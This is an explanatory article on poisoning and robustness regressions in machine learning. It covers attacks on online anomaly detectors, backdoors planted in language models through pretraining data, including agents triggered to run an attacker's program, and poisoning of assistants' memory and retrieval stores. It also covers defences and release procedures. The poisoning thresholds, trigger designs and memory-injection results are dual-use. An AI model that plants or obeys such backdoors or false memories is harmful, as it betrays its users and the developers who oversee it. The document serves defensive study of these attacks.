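Patching software is therefore neither always possible nor always faster than updating a model's defences. The remaining difference is what developers know after a repair. Once the payroll programmers have installed a parameterised query, they know that no typed text, including text nobody has tried, can alter that command until someone changes the relevant code. The engineers who retrained the recruitment assistant know how often a particular set of attacks worked against one version of it. They can learn more through further tests or, in some classifiers, a guarantee for small alterations, but they have to establish the results again for the next version.

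## How can an attacker use the fact that a system goes on learning?

If a system learns from the data it receives in use, an attacker who supplies some of that data can influence its later behaviour. For example, when a spam filter or its user accepts a message as legitimate, the next update treats it as an example of good mail, and similar messages become more likely to reach the inbox, so an attacker can influence the filter just by sending mail. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) describe such an attacker as someone who can add to the training data but cannot change what is already there.

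Developers often give attackers an opening by updating a system to keep up with drift. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of detectors that watch for attacks on industrial plants. Normal sensor readings shift over the years, so operators retrain these detectors on data from the running plant. An attacker who imitates a faulty sensor during retraining can train the detector to treat such readings as normal, and it will then miss the real attack.

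### Degrading a model, changing one verdict, planting a backdoor

Availability poisoning makes a model worse on nearly everything, until people stop using it. In an early attack on a spam filter, researchers sent spam that contained long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block real mail. Operators usually notice this kind of attack because accuracy and other standard measures drop sharply, but by then the damaged model may already be in use.

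Targeted poisoning changes the verdict on a few chosen inputs and barely affects overall scores. If a criminal gets one program past a detector that testers check on 10,000 files, measured accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. The attack is easy when the attacker controls the labels, since a few near-copies labelled "benign" may be enough. Attackers who submit malware samples usually don't control the labels, so they have to use clean-label poisoning, which relies only on the choice of examples. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite a proof that no general defence is possible against attacks on a whole subgroup of inputs.

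A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a trigger appears in the input. In 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and relabeled those pictures as a class they had chosen. The classifier then put any picture with the patch into that class. Other researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. Unlike targeted poisoning, a backdoor lets the attacker choose the inputs later, because the trigger can be added to any of them. A tester who doesn't know the trigger will probably never try it, so the model can pass every normal test.

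### Steering a running mean

How much data an attacker needs depends on how the system learns. Kloft and Laskov worked this out for an anomaly detector, a program that looks for events unlike the normal ones it has seen. They chose a simple type that many intrusion detection systems have used. It represents each web request as a point x, computes the mean c of n normal requests, and raises an alarm when

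‖x − c‖ > r

The detector therefore accepts everything within distance r of the mean. It also learns online, using each accepted request to update the mean.

Suppose an attacker has a harmful request that lies a distance D outside the boundary. To get it accepted, they must move the mean by D toward it. The best approach is to send harmless requests that lie exactly on the boundary on that side, since these move the mean furthest of any requests the detector still accepts.

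If the detector keeps every point, the first such request moves the mean by r/(n + 1), the next by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i requests the total is about

r · ln(1 + i/n)

Setting this equal to D shows that the attacker needs about n(e^(D/r) − 1) requests. Each request moves the mean less than the one before, because the detector is averaging more points.

If the detector instead keeps the number of points fixed at n, and each new request replaces a point at the current mean, every attack request moves the mean by the same amount, r/n. The attacker then needs only nD/r requests. The table gives both results for n = 1,000, assuming that the attacker supplies every new point.

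| Distance the mean must move | Requests needed if the detector keeps every point | Requests needed if each new point replaces one at the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18r | 197 | 180 |
| r | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2r | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5r | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Keeping every point is safer, but it defeats the purpose of online learning. After a million requests, each new one moves the mean by about a millionth of the distance between them, so the detector barely follows honest changes either. If the detector replaces points instead, n sets how fast it adapts. When honest traffic shifts by less than r, a detector with n = 1,000 covers half of the shift in about 693 requests, and one with n = 100 does so in about 69. But the attacker also needs only a tenth as many requests to steer the faster detector, because the same update rule applies to honest changes and attacks.

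Other replacement rules don't help much. Dropping the oldest point or a random one gives the attacker the same steady progress on average. The mean still moved in proportion to the number of attack requests when the rule dropped the point nearest to the new one, which had looked more promising because it keeps the stored points varied.

The top row of the table matters most in practice. Kloft and Laskov found that 20 types of real exploit against web software lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary of a detector trained on 1,000 normal requests. At these distances the exponential formula gives nearly the same result as the linear one, so even a detector that never discards data would have offered little protection if the attacker had supplied all the new data.

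### An attacker who supplies only part of the data

On a real website, honest visitors keep sending requests too, and these pull the mean back. Let ν be the attacker's share of new requests. An attack request moves the mean forward by r/n, while an honest one moves it back by D/n on average, where D is now the distance the mean has already moved. The two effects balance when νr = (1 − ν)D, so the mean can't be expected to move further than

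D = r · ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the mean by at most about 0.05r, however long they continue. Moving it by 2r would take two thirds of the traffic. This limit does not depend on the number of stored points n, which affects only how quickly the attacker reaches it.

This is a much stronger guarantee than the exponential one, but it assumes that the detector learns from every honest request. In reality, a boundary that has moved will exclude some honest requests, which then no longer pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit α on the false-alarm rate. If the rate exceeds α, the operator loads a saved safe version of the detector and pauses learning. The limit on the attacker's progress becomes

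D ≤ r · (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058r, compared with 0.053r in the ideal case. The operator has to know the false-alarm rate before the detector learns from new data, so Kloft and Laskov suggest delayed learning, in which the system stores incoming requests for perhaps 24 hours and checks them before using them.

They tested the theory on recorded web traffic. Depending on the exploit, the attacker needed to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of all requests. For the exploit that required the most, a simulated attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, as the formula predicted.

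How hard it is for an attacker to supply 15% of the traffic depends on the size of the site. If honest visitors send 10 million requests a day, the attacker must add about 1.8 million, which is expensive and easy to notice. If they send 1,000, the attacker needs only about 180. An attacker could also deliberately push false alarms over the limit, which stops the detector from learning, so it falls behind as honest traffic changes. The bounds apply only to this simple detector, and nobody has comparable bounds for large neural networks.

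### Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal

The best-known attack on a system that learned from its users targeted Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay's website said the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within a day Tay was posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Vassilev and colleagues list the incident as the first real-world poisoning attack, because Microsoft was updating Tay in real time from its conversations.

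Learning may explain only part of what happened with Tay. Microsoft blamed a coordinated group that had exploited a vulnerability, and Engadget's *Microsoft shows what it learned from its Tay AI's racist tirade* (2016) describes the vulnerability as a way to make Tay repeat offensive statements. A chatbot can repeat a sentence on request without learning anything. Microsoft had stress-tested Tay before release, but had not prepared for a group that set out to abuse it.

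Two less famous incidents are better evidence of poisoning. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of e-mails to Gmail in several campaigns to retrain its spam filter to let their later messages through. On VirusTotal, somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, which caused that family to be misclassified. In both incidents, as with Tay, the attackers acted after the system's release and relied on its continuing to update. Vassilev and colleagues still consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but services that accept data from anyone give attackers that control.

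### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Language models do most of their learning in pretraining, when developers train them on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker can try to add text to the next model's training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be more text than an attacker could realistically supply.

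In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, covering all four sizes, were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger ones received far more clean data. The other half, all from the two smaller sizes, received half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

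They measured gibberish by perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

exp( −(1/T) · Σᵢ log pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability of token i given the text before it. A perplexity of 200 means that the text is as unpredictable, on average, as a random choice among 200 tokens. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the average rise was above 200 for every model size, while text without the trigger stayed normal. With 100 documents, the attack did not work at any size.

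The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required a fixed percentage of the training data, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents for the largest model. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples required.

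For comparison, the study cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. Anthropic's own account of the study is more cautious about the danger. The main obstacle for attackers has been getting particular pages into a training set, and someone who could guarantee a place for one page could always make that page longer. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and the study did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

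In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues did test this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, with a more dangerous behaviour: the backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. All training after pretraining was clean. In one test, 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, and the trigger was a kind of file path that occurs naturally on the target's machines. The largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. The rates for the two smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1%.

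Normal testing did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. They also almost never ran the command without a trigger. A rare trigger phrase planted in unrelated material was much less effective, at 10.5% for the largest model.

When Hu and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, or 0.0005% of the data, the rare phrase still worked on 1.4% of requests. That rate comes from a single training run and is slightly higher than the rate with 20 times as many documents, so chance clearly plays a part. But the attacker had ten times the 250 documents used in the gibberish experiment and succeeded far less often, so 250 is a poor guide to how many an attacker would need to make a model take harmful actions. Attacks became more effective as the models grew, but all three models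 learned from the same amount of text, so the study doesn't show what happens when the clean data grows too.

### Provenance and filtering

The obvious defence is to control what enters the training data. Provenance records show where each item came from, so a developer can prefer trusted sources and give less weight to anonymous web pages. The records do not show that a source is honest, or that nobody has altered its pages. Some developers can't be selective, such as those who build malware detectors, which have to learn from criminals' own files.

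Filtering, or data sanitisation, is an attempt to detect poisoned examples by their content or their effect on the model. One early method trains the model with and without each new example and discards those that lower its accuracy. This suits availability poisoning, but an example that changes the model's output for only one program, or only for inputs with a trigger, would usually pass. The method also requires a great deal of training. Other methods look for examples that differ from the rest, and work best when the attacker has supplied a large part of the data. Severi and colleagues found that some of these methods failed against clean-label backdoors in malware detectors.

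Filtering is harder when an attack needs only a small absolute number of poisoned documents. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and a filter catches 90% of them, 250 remain, which was enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. To leave only 100, the filter would have to catch 96%. Hu and colleagues report that their most effective poison was ordinary prose, which contains little for a filter to recognise.

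Developers can also inspect the finished model. Some methods search for the smallest change to an input that reliably produces one particular answer, because that change may be a backdoor's trigger. These methods generally assume a fixed trigger, such as a patch in one place, and most were designed for image classifiers. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

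Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can examine the data and the trained model after the attacker has committed to particular documents. The defender has this advantage when a developer trains a model once from a stored dataset, but it is much smaller in online learning, where the attacker can see how the system has changed and send more data.

### Limiting what a few examples can do

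If some poison will get through, the developer can try to limit its effect. One way is to divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. This can give a certified bound, which holds for every possible set of poisoned examples up to a certain number. Suppose 1,000 models classify a file, and 700 vote "malicious" and 300 "benign". If the developer assigns training files to parts by their content alone, each poisoned file can affect only one model and so change one vote. The verdict is therefore safe against any k poisoned files as long as

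k < (700 − 300) / 2 = 200

The drawback is that each model learns from only a thousandth of the data, so it will usually be less accurate. Also, 199 files are less than 0.01% of the 2.6 million training files that Joyce and colleagues used, and a determined criminal could submit more. For large language models, training hundreds of separate copies would cost too much.

Robust aggregation applies a similar idea to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server. If the server averages the updates, a single device can do a lot of damage. Suppose 99 devices send the value 1 for some parameter and one sends 1,001. The average is 11, while the median is still 1. Many published aggregation rules similarly exclude unusual updates or limit their influence.

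Attackers can get around some defenses by keeping each malicious update close to the honest ones, much as the attacker in Kloft and Laskov's analysis stays on the boundary of what the detector accepts. Vassilev and colleagues report that limiting the size of updates and adding random noise gives some protection but usually lowers accuracy. The model forgets most backdoors planted through such updates if the compromised devices stop taking part regularly.

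### Poisoned memory and retrieval stores

An assistant with a memory can be poisoned without any training. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a set of tests for such attacks, describes the memory after session t as

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

where τₜ is the record of the session and U is whatever procedure the system uses to update its notes. The attacker in these tests can alter what one of the agent's tools returns in one session, and nothing else. If the agent saves the false content, it can come back in later sessions from which the attacker is absent.

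*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied documents meant to make an assistant store a false note about its user, such as a preference for a certain brand. The attack succeeds only if the assistant saves the note, retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it. The researchers measured each step for six leading models of spring 2026.

When models chose what to save, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored false notes about preferences and beliefs in 64.2% of attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 99.8%. Models stored notes meant to change an agent's later actions less often, at rates from 6.5% for Sonnet 4.6 to 97.0% for GPT-5.4. A saved note was retrieved 90% to 98% of the time when the user asked about a related subject, but only 3% to 18% of the time otherwise. Over all three steps, the attack changed the assistant's behaviour in 41.0% to 73.9% of related conversations, and an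 agent's actions in 3.0% to 66.0% of related tasks.

The models differed mostly in what they saved. Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored the notes about actions, but it acted on such a note 60% of the time when one was present and relevant. The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants, and 22 to 24 worked on each. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the results show that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

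Companies are already trying something similar for advertising. *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (Microsoft, 2026) reported more than 50 different hidden prompts that 31 companies in 14 industries had put behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button opened the user's own assistant with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. These figures count attempts, and some assistants may have ignored the instruction.

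Attackers can also poison retrieval stores, the document collections that assistants search. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes how an attack called AgentPoison used planted entries to take over an agent's actions, and how later attacks got the agent to save the harmful material itself, for instance from a web page. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that several earlier attacks required direct access to the stored collection. An attacker is less likely to have that access to a company's private archive than to a store built from web pages. Poisoning a shared store can also do wider harm than planting a false note in one user's personal memory, because the entry can affect everyone who uses the store.

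Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to save and retrieve memories more readily were easier to exploit. An assistant that saves less is safer, but it will also forget things its user wanted it to remember. Dash and colleagues also found that existing defences against prompt injection did not cover memory poisoning.

Defences designed for memory do better, but not on every model. Instructing GPT-5.5 not to save notes just because outside documents contained orders to do so left the attack success rate for preference notes at 94.6%. An automatically improved version of the instruction cut it to 1.2%, or 15.2% when the attacker could adapt to the defence. On Kimi K2.6, the same method reduced the rate from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an adaptive attacker raised it to 64.6%. Combining the simple instruction with labels that mark outside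 text as untrusted kept the rate on Kimi K2.6 at about 3%, whether or not the attacker adapted, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still saved more than half of the false notes.

### Delay and rollback

Delaying learning helps only if the operator uses the time to check new data. Some assistants leave the choice of what to remember to a separate program that runs after the conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues consider this a weakness, because the program has already taken in the harmful text by the time it decides. With Kloft and Laskov's 24-hour delay, by contrast, the operator measures the false-alarm rate before the detector learns anything. A longer delay allows more thorough checks, but leaves the system out of date for longer.

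Rollback replaces a poisoned model with an earlier version. The operator has to notice the attack and know which version is clean, and rolling back discards whatever the system has learned from honest data since that version. Poison forensics can trace a known failure back to the training examples that caused it, so that the developer can remove them and retrain. Neither method helps with a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

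If a language model was poisoned in pretraining, returning to a version from before the poisoning may mean repeating most of the training. Further training on clean data takes less computation but is unreliable. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and that the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Hu and colleagues put their agents through three stages of clean training, and the backdoor became effective only after the first stage had taught the model to act as an assistant.

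A poisoned memory is easier to repair, because it is text that a person can read and delete. The user still has to recognise the false note, and a made-up preference for a certain brand may look like something they once said.

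## What happens to robustness when a model is updated?

An update can expose some inputs that the old model protected, even if nobody has poisoned the data and the new model is more robust on average. Suppose a tester attacks the old model on 1,000 inputs and finds no successful alteration for 600 of them. The new model withstands attack on 70 of the other 400 inputs but fails on 30 of the 600. Robust accuracy, the usual measure, rises from 60% to 64%, but 5% of the previously protected inputs are now exposed, and a customer who relied on one of them is worse off.

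### Counting what an update breaks

Software engineers say that a program has regressed when an update breaks something that used to work. The equivalent for a classifier is a negative flip, an input that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, take the measure from earlier work by Yan and colleagues. On m test inputs it is

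Negative flip rate = (1/m) · Σⱼ 1[ old(xⱼ) = yⱼ and new(xⱼ) ≠ yⱼ ]

Here old(xⱼ) and new(xⱼ) are the two models' answers for input j, and yⱼ is the correct answer. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Angioni and colleagues then applied the idea to attacks. A robustness negative flip is an input on which the tester finds no attack against the old model but does find one against the new model:

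Robustness negative flip rate = (1/m) · Σⱼ 1[ old(x′ⱼ) = yⱼ and new(x″ⱼ) ≠ yⱼ ]

The altered input x′ⱼ is the most damaging version of xⱼ that the tester can find against the old model, and x″ⱼ is the most damaging version the tester can find against the new model. The tester has to search for each separately, because replaying the old attacks on the new model would show only whether it resists alterations designed for the old one.

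In the example, the robustness negative flip rate is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%, while the share of protected inputs that became exposed is 30 out of 600, or 5%. Published rates usually divide by all test inputs, so they understate the loss to people who had protection. Robust accuracy reflects only gains minus losses, so a new model that gained 340 inputs and lost 300 would also score 64%.

### Seven image classifiers

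Angioni and colleagues took seven models from RobustBench, all built to resist small changes to CIFAR-10 images, and treated every ordered pair as a possible update. They generated new attacks against each model on 2,000 test images, using 50 iterations of a gradient-based search. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, which is the usual limit.

In the 21 pairs where the replacement was more robust overall, the robustness negative flip rate ranged from 2.5% to 6.3%, or roughly 4.5% to 11% of the pictures that the old model had protected. In the other 21 pairs, where the replacement was less robust, the rate ranged from 5.25% to 10.9%.

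Average robust accuracy can hide how many individual pictures an update affects. In one pair of models, robust accuracy rose from 55.85% to 55.95%, a net gain of two pictures, but 126 pictures gained protection and 124 lost it.

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed nearly all of these losses, because the new model still classified those pictures correctly when they weren't attacked. In the updates that the researchers studied most closely, pictures that lost robustness and were also misclassified without an attack made up less than about 0.03% of the test set.

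The seven models differ in design and training method, so replacing one with another is a bigger change than a monthly retraining with some extra data, and routine updates may cause fewer flips. The search for attacks can also create apparent flips, because an exposed picture looks protected if the tester misses an attack that works on the old model. A tester can estimate this error by attacking the old model twice from different random starting points and counting the disagreements.

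### Training a model to keep what the old one had

Yan and colleagues' remedy for ordinary negative flips is positive-congruent training. It adds a penalty to the usual loss when the new model departs from the old one, with a larger penalty on examples that the old model got right:

min over f of Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ · (α + β · 1[old is right on xᵢ]) · D(f(xᵢ), old(xᵢ)) ]

Here f(xᵢ) and old(xᵢ) are the new and old models' scores for the possible classes, and D is half the squared distance between them. If the old model scores a picture 5 for "truck" and 1 for "horse", and the new one scores it 3 and 2, D is ½ · (2² + 1²) = 2.5. The weight α applies to every example, β adds to it where the old model was right, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty.

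Positive-congruent training uses only unaltered examples, so nothing in it rewards the new model for withstanding attack. Angioni and colleagues first tried adding adversarial training to it directly. They then designed robustness-congruent adversarial training, which solves

min over f of Σᵢ max over x′ in B(xᵢ) of [ γ · L(yᵢ, f(x′)) + α · D(f(x′), src(x′)) + β · 1[old is right on x′] · D(f(x′), old(x′)) ]

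The maximum makes the method train on attacked inputs, as in ordinary adversarial training. The γ term rewards correct answers on those inputs. The α term keeps the model close to src, a more robust model that the developer has already trained and wants to release. Training starts from the parameters of src, so the developer doesn't have to repeat the intensive training that made it robust. The β term pulls the model towards the old one, but only on attacked inputs that the old model still classified correctly. The three weights add up to 1, and γ was 0.1 or less in every combination the researchers tried, so training consists mostly of imitating the two existing models.

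They tested the methods on ten CIFAR-10 updates in which the new model was both more accurate and more robust than the old one. They left out four other such updates because their robustness negative flip rates were below 3%, so these ten are the harder cases. The table gives averages over the ten, calculated from the individual results.

| Update method | Errors on unaltered pictures | Negative flips | Errors under attack | Robustness negative flips |
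|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simply replace the old model | 12.1% | 2.9% | 39.2% | 4.9% |
| Positive-congruent training | 7.4% | 1.3% | 54.3% | 16.0% |
| The same with adversarial training added | 9.5% | 1.7% | 43.6% | 7.1% |
| Robustness-congruent adversarial training | 10.4% | 1.9% | 39.5% | 4.7% |

Positive-congruent training gave the best results on unaltered pictures but greatly increased errors under attack, in the worst case from 40.65% to 84.05%. A developer who measured only accuracy and ordinary flips would have chosen this method.

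The robustness-congruent method reduced ordinary negative flips by about a third without much loss of robustness. It reduced the flips it was designed to prevent by only 0.18 percentage points on average, and in three of the ten updates it increased them. The reported standard deviation of each flip rate is about 0.5 points, so the 0.18-point improvement could be chance.

The 2025 journal version adds four updates on ImageNet, with somewhat better results. Angioni and colleagues report that robustness negative flips fell in every update, by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points from starting rates of 2.1% to 2.9%. When they applied the method to four updates in a row, each update still exposed about 2% of the test images. If those were different images each time, more than 7% lost protection at some point. The method also requires the developer to keep the old model and run it throughout training.

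### What the statistical guarantee promises

Angioni and colleagues also prove a result about training with a limit on flips. Consider the best possible model f* whose error rate on inputs that the old model handled is at most ε. In the robust version, "handled" means withstood every allowed alteration, so ε = 5% would permit the 30 losses among 600 in the first example. A developer who trains on n examples, of which the old model handled n₀, gets a model f̂. With high probability,

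Risk(f̂) − Risk(f*) ≤ 2B(n)

Risk of f̂ on inputs the old model handled ≤ ε + 2B(n₀)

The error term B(n) generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. Training without the limit on regression gives the same rate, so in theory the limit does not prevent a model from learning as more data arrives.

The proof assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging distribution, and that the training data are independent of the old model. When a malware detector is retrained monthly, drift breaks the first assumption, and reusing old files usually breaks the second. The proof also assumes that training finds the best model under the limit, while real adversarial training uses approximate attacks and optimisation. The proof gives a reason to expect the approach to work with enough data, but it doesn't predict a flip rate for any particular release.

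### Malware that becomes invisible again

In malware detection, a negative flip can mean that a detector misses a known threat after an update. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, measured these flips in detectors that learn mainly from each new batch of apps because retraining on all the data now takes too many resources. They cite about 450,000 new malware samples a day. Their main datasets cover 2017 to 2019 and 2014 to 2018, and they updated the detectors every three months.

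With common methods for learning from new batches, updates typically caused 3% to 6% of malware in the first dataset to go from detected to missed, even though the detectors' average performance on old data stayed high. Regression is therefore different from forgetting, which is a fall in average performance on earlier data. Forgetting equals the negative flip rate (the share of samples that go from correctly to incorrectly classified) minus the rate of newly corrected mistakes, so a detector can show no forgetting and still miss hundreds of threats it used to detect.

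Adding positive-congruent training cut the flips by about half or more, in one case from 6.44% to 1.87% for a simple linear detector. The loss in detection varied. For one learning method on the 2014–2018 data, flips fell from 2.92% to 1.75%, but the share of malware detected also fell, from 85.0% to 81.2%. Retraining on all the old and new data, where feasible, did much better on both measures, with 0.54% flips and 92.3% of malware detected.

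Attackers can exploit these losses. *MADAR* (2025) describes a "retrograde malware attack", in which criminals bring back old malware, or a slightly changed version, after updates have left the detector unable to recognise it. Antivirus products can still identify exact copies by their signatures, but Ghiani and colleagues point out that signatures fail when the malware changes slightly. They also note that a few Android malware families stay dominant for years by producing new variants, so old threats remain relevant.

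These experiments counted lost detections of unaltered malware and did not measure resistance to evasion. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) examines a detector that regularly realigns its representation of older, labelled malware with that of newer samples, few of which are labelled. Standard defences are built on the assumption that the data stay the same, so robustness learned on the older malware may not protect the detector against evasion by the newer malware.

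### A design whose protection survives retraining

Some protection comes from a model's structure and doesn't depend on what the model learns. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, built such a detector for Android apps. Many attacks on malware detectors work by adding harmless code until it outweighs the evidence of harm. Their detector treats an app as a set S of features, such as permissions and function calls, and computes

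Score(S) = b + Σⱼ wⱼ · max { φⱼ(s) : s in S }, with every wⱼ ≥ 0

Each φⱼ(s) is a number the model has learned to compute from a feature s. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, and no weight is negative, so doing so can't reduce the malware score. This argument still holds after retraining changes the weights and the functions φⱼ.

The researchers trained a malware detector with restricted weights on apps from 2021 and then updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps. They tested it from July 2022 to December 2024, attacking the current version each month because robustness "may change with every update". None of their five attacks succeeded in those 30 months, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model and could add up to 100 pieces of code to each app. Against the version without the restriction on weights, the strongest attack hid 96.5% of the malware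 that the model would otherwise have detected.

The restriction reduced accuracy because the model could no longer count harmless features in an app's favour. On unattacked apps, the F1 score was 38.4 out of 100, compared with 48.1 without the restriction. An older way of imposing the same property on a neural network scored only 13.1, so the loss in accuracy has shrunk. The guarantee covers only attacks that add to an app, not those that remove or disguise code.

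Updates can still cause negative flips in this design. The detector catches a malicious app despite any additions exactly when it flags the unaltered app, so the two kinds of negative flip are the same for malware. Comparing the old and new verdicts on the unaltered malware in a test set therefore finds every negative flip in that malware, without a search for attacks.

### Safeguards after fine-tuning and compression

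One of a language model's safeguards is its learned tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which depends on the same parameters as its other abilities. When a company fine-tunes the model on the company's documents, the loss usually measures only how well the model reproduces them. This loss does not penalise the model for refusing less, so the tendency survives only if the parameter changes happen not to affect it.

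The damage can matter even when it is small on average. In the experiments that Kaplan describes, fine-tuning on insecure code made misaligned answers nearly ten times as common, though still rare, and damage from fine-tuning on harmful medical advice could stay hidden in the default setting. Both kinds of training data were harmful, so the results don't show how often fine-tuning on ordinary business documents would cause such damage.

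Compression rounds the parameters without using any new examples. The rounding errors are small and should rarely change an answer that the model gives with high probability. They are more likely to change a close decision, such as a refusal that the model gave only slightly more often than not. Attackers look for requests that the model only narrowly refuses, while standard benchmarks mostly contain ordinary questions. A compressed model can therefore keep its benchmark scores but stop refusing some requests, so the developer has to test the compressed version itself.

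Researchers already use negative flips to measure what language models lose in version updates and in training on people's preferences, according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026). A developer can do the same for refusals by giving both versions the same requests, repeating each one many times because a model's answers vary. If the old version refuses 20 times out of 20 and the new one 17 times out of 20, a single trial would probably show no difference. But someone who makes ten independent attempts at a 15% failure rate has an 80% chance of getting at least one answer.

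### Why vulnerable models stay in service

A developer with a better model may be unable to release it quickly, because other code can depend on the pattern of the old model's outputs, as Evtimov and colleagues found in 2020. For example, a malware product might quarantine any file that scores above 0.9. If a new detector gives most malware scores between 0.7 and 0.9, the product will let that malware through, even though the new detector ranks files better than the old one did. The developer can run both versions until programmers have enough new data to adapt the code, but this is too slow for urgent fixes.

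Evtimov and colleagues found that many vulnerabilities came from the rules for combining the outputs of several models, and that making each model more accurate did not remove them. They recommend leaving the main model unchanged and adding separate defences around it, which developers can update much faster.

While two versions run side by side, security depends on how the product combines them. Suppose the 1,000 inputs in the first example are all malicious files. Both versions protect 570 of them, and only those are safe if an attacker can choose which version to face, perhaps because some customers haven't updated. If the product blocks a file whenever either version flags it, at least 670 are safe, because for each of these files at least one version flags every altered form the tester tried. This approach requires twice the computation and causes more false alarms.

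### A release procedure

A reasonable procedure starts with fixed regression cases, which are inputs the new model must handle because the old one did. They include attacks the developer has already dealt with and malware customers have encountered. They take little compute to run, and their results are easy to compare between releases. Evtimov and colleagues proposed a public database of known failures, which would let developers test against cases others had found. Fixed cases can't reveal new attacks, and they become less useful if developers train on them.

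Next, testers should run new adaptive attacks on both versions, with the same time and number of attempts for each. A fair baseline requires new attacks on the old version too. For most models, only this step measures robustness negative flips directly, and it is also the most expensive step. It misses attacks that the testers fail to find, and the two results are hard to compare if testers have practiced for years on the old version and for a week on the new one.

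The developer then compares the flips with a limit set in advance. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* discusses work by Xie and colleagues that builds such a limit into training by requiring the negative flip rate to be zero or at most a chosen constant. A limit in testing needs a margin for chance. Although 5% of 600 protected inputs is 30, a tester with a sample of that size should see no more than about 20 flips to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all protected inputs have become exposed.

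A limit on the flip rate for each release also lets losses build up. Once an input has flipped, it no longer counts as protected, so the next comparison excludes it. Twelve monthly updates that each expose 2% of the original inputs could together expose up to 24% of them. The developer should compare each release with a fixed earlier version as well as with the last one. The rate also counts all flips equally, although no longer detecting one widespread virus can do more harm than no longer detecting 50 rare ones.

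If the new model passes, the developer can release it in stages, starting with a small share of users. It helps to run both versions on the same inputs and have analysts examine the files that only the old version flags. This can reveal negative flips before anyone has labelled the files, but not files that both versions get wrong. A small trial can also miss rare attacks. If a service scans a million files a day and five of them use a newly exposed trick, one will appear in a trial on 1% of the files about every 20 days. Attackers may also wait until everyone has the new version.

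Finally, the developer needs a way to roll back the update, which means keeping the old model and the code that depends on its outputs working. As with a poisoned model, someone has to notice the problem first. Rolling back also restores the old model's weaknesses, including its vulnerability on the 70 inputs in the example where only the new model was robust.

### How strict the limit should be

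A strict limit on flips can stop a model from learning what it needs to. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes this problem for image classifiers that have to learn new classes. Protecting the old classes can leave the model too little room to fit the new ones. The fall in detection that Ghiani and colleagues measured on their 2014–2018 data may have a similar cause.

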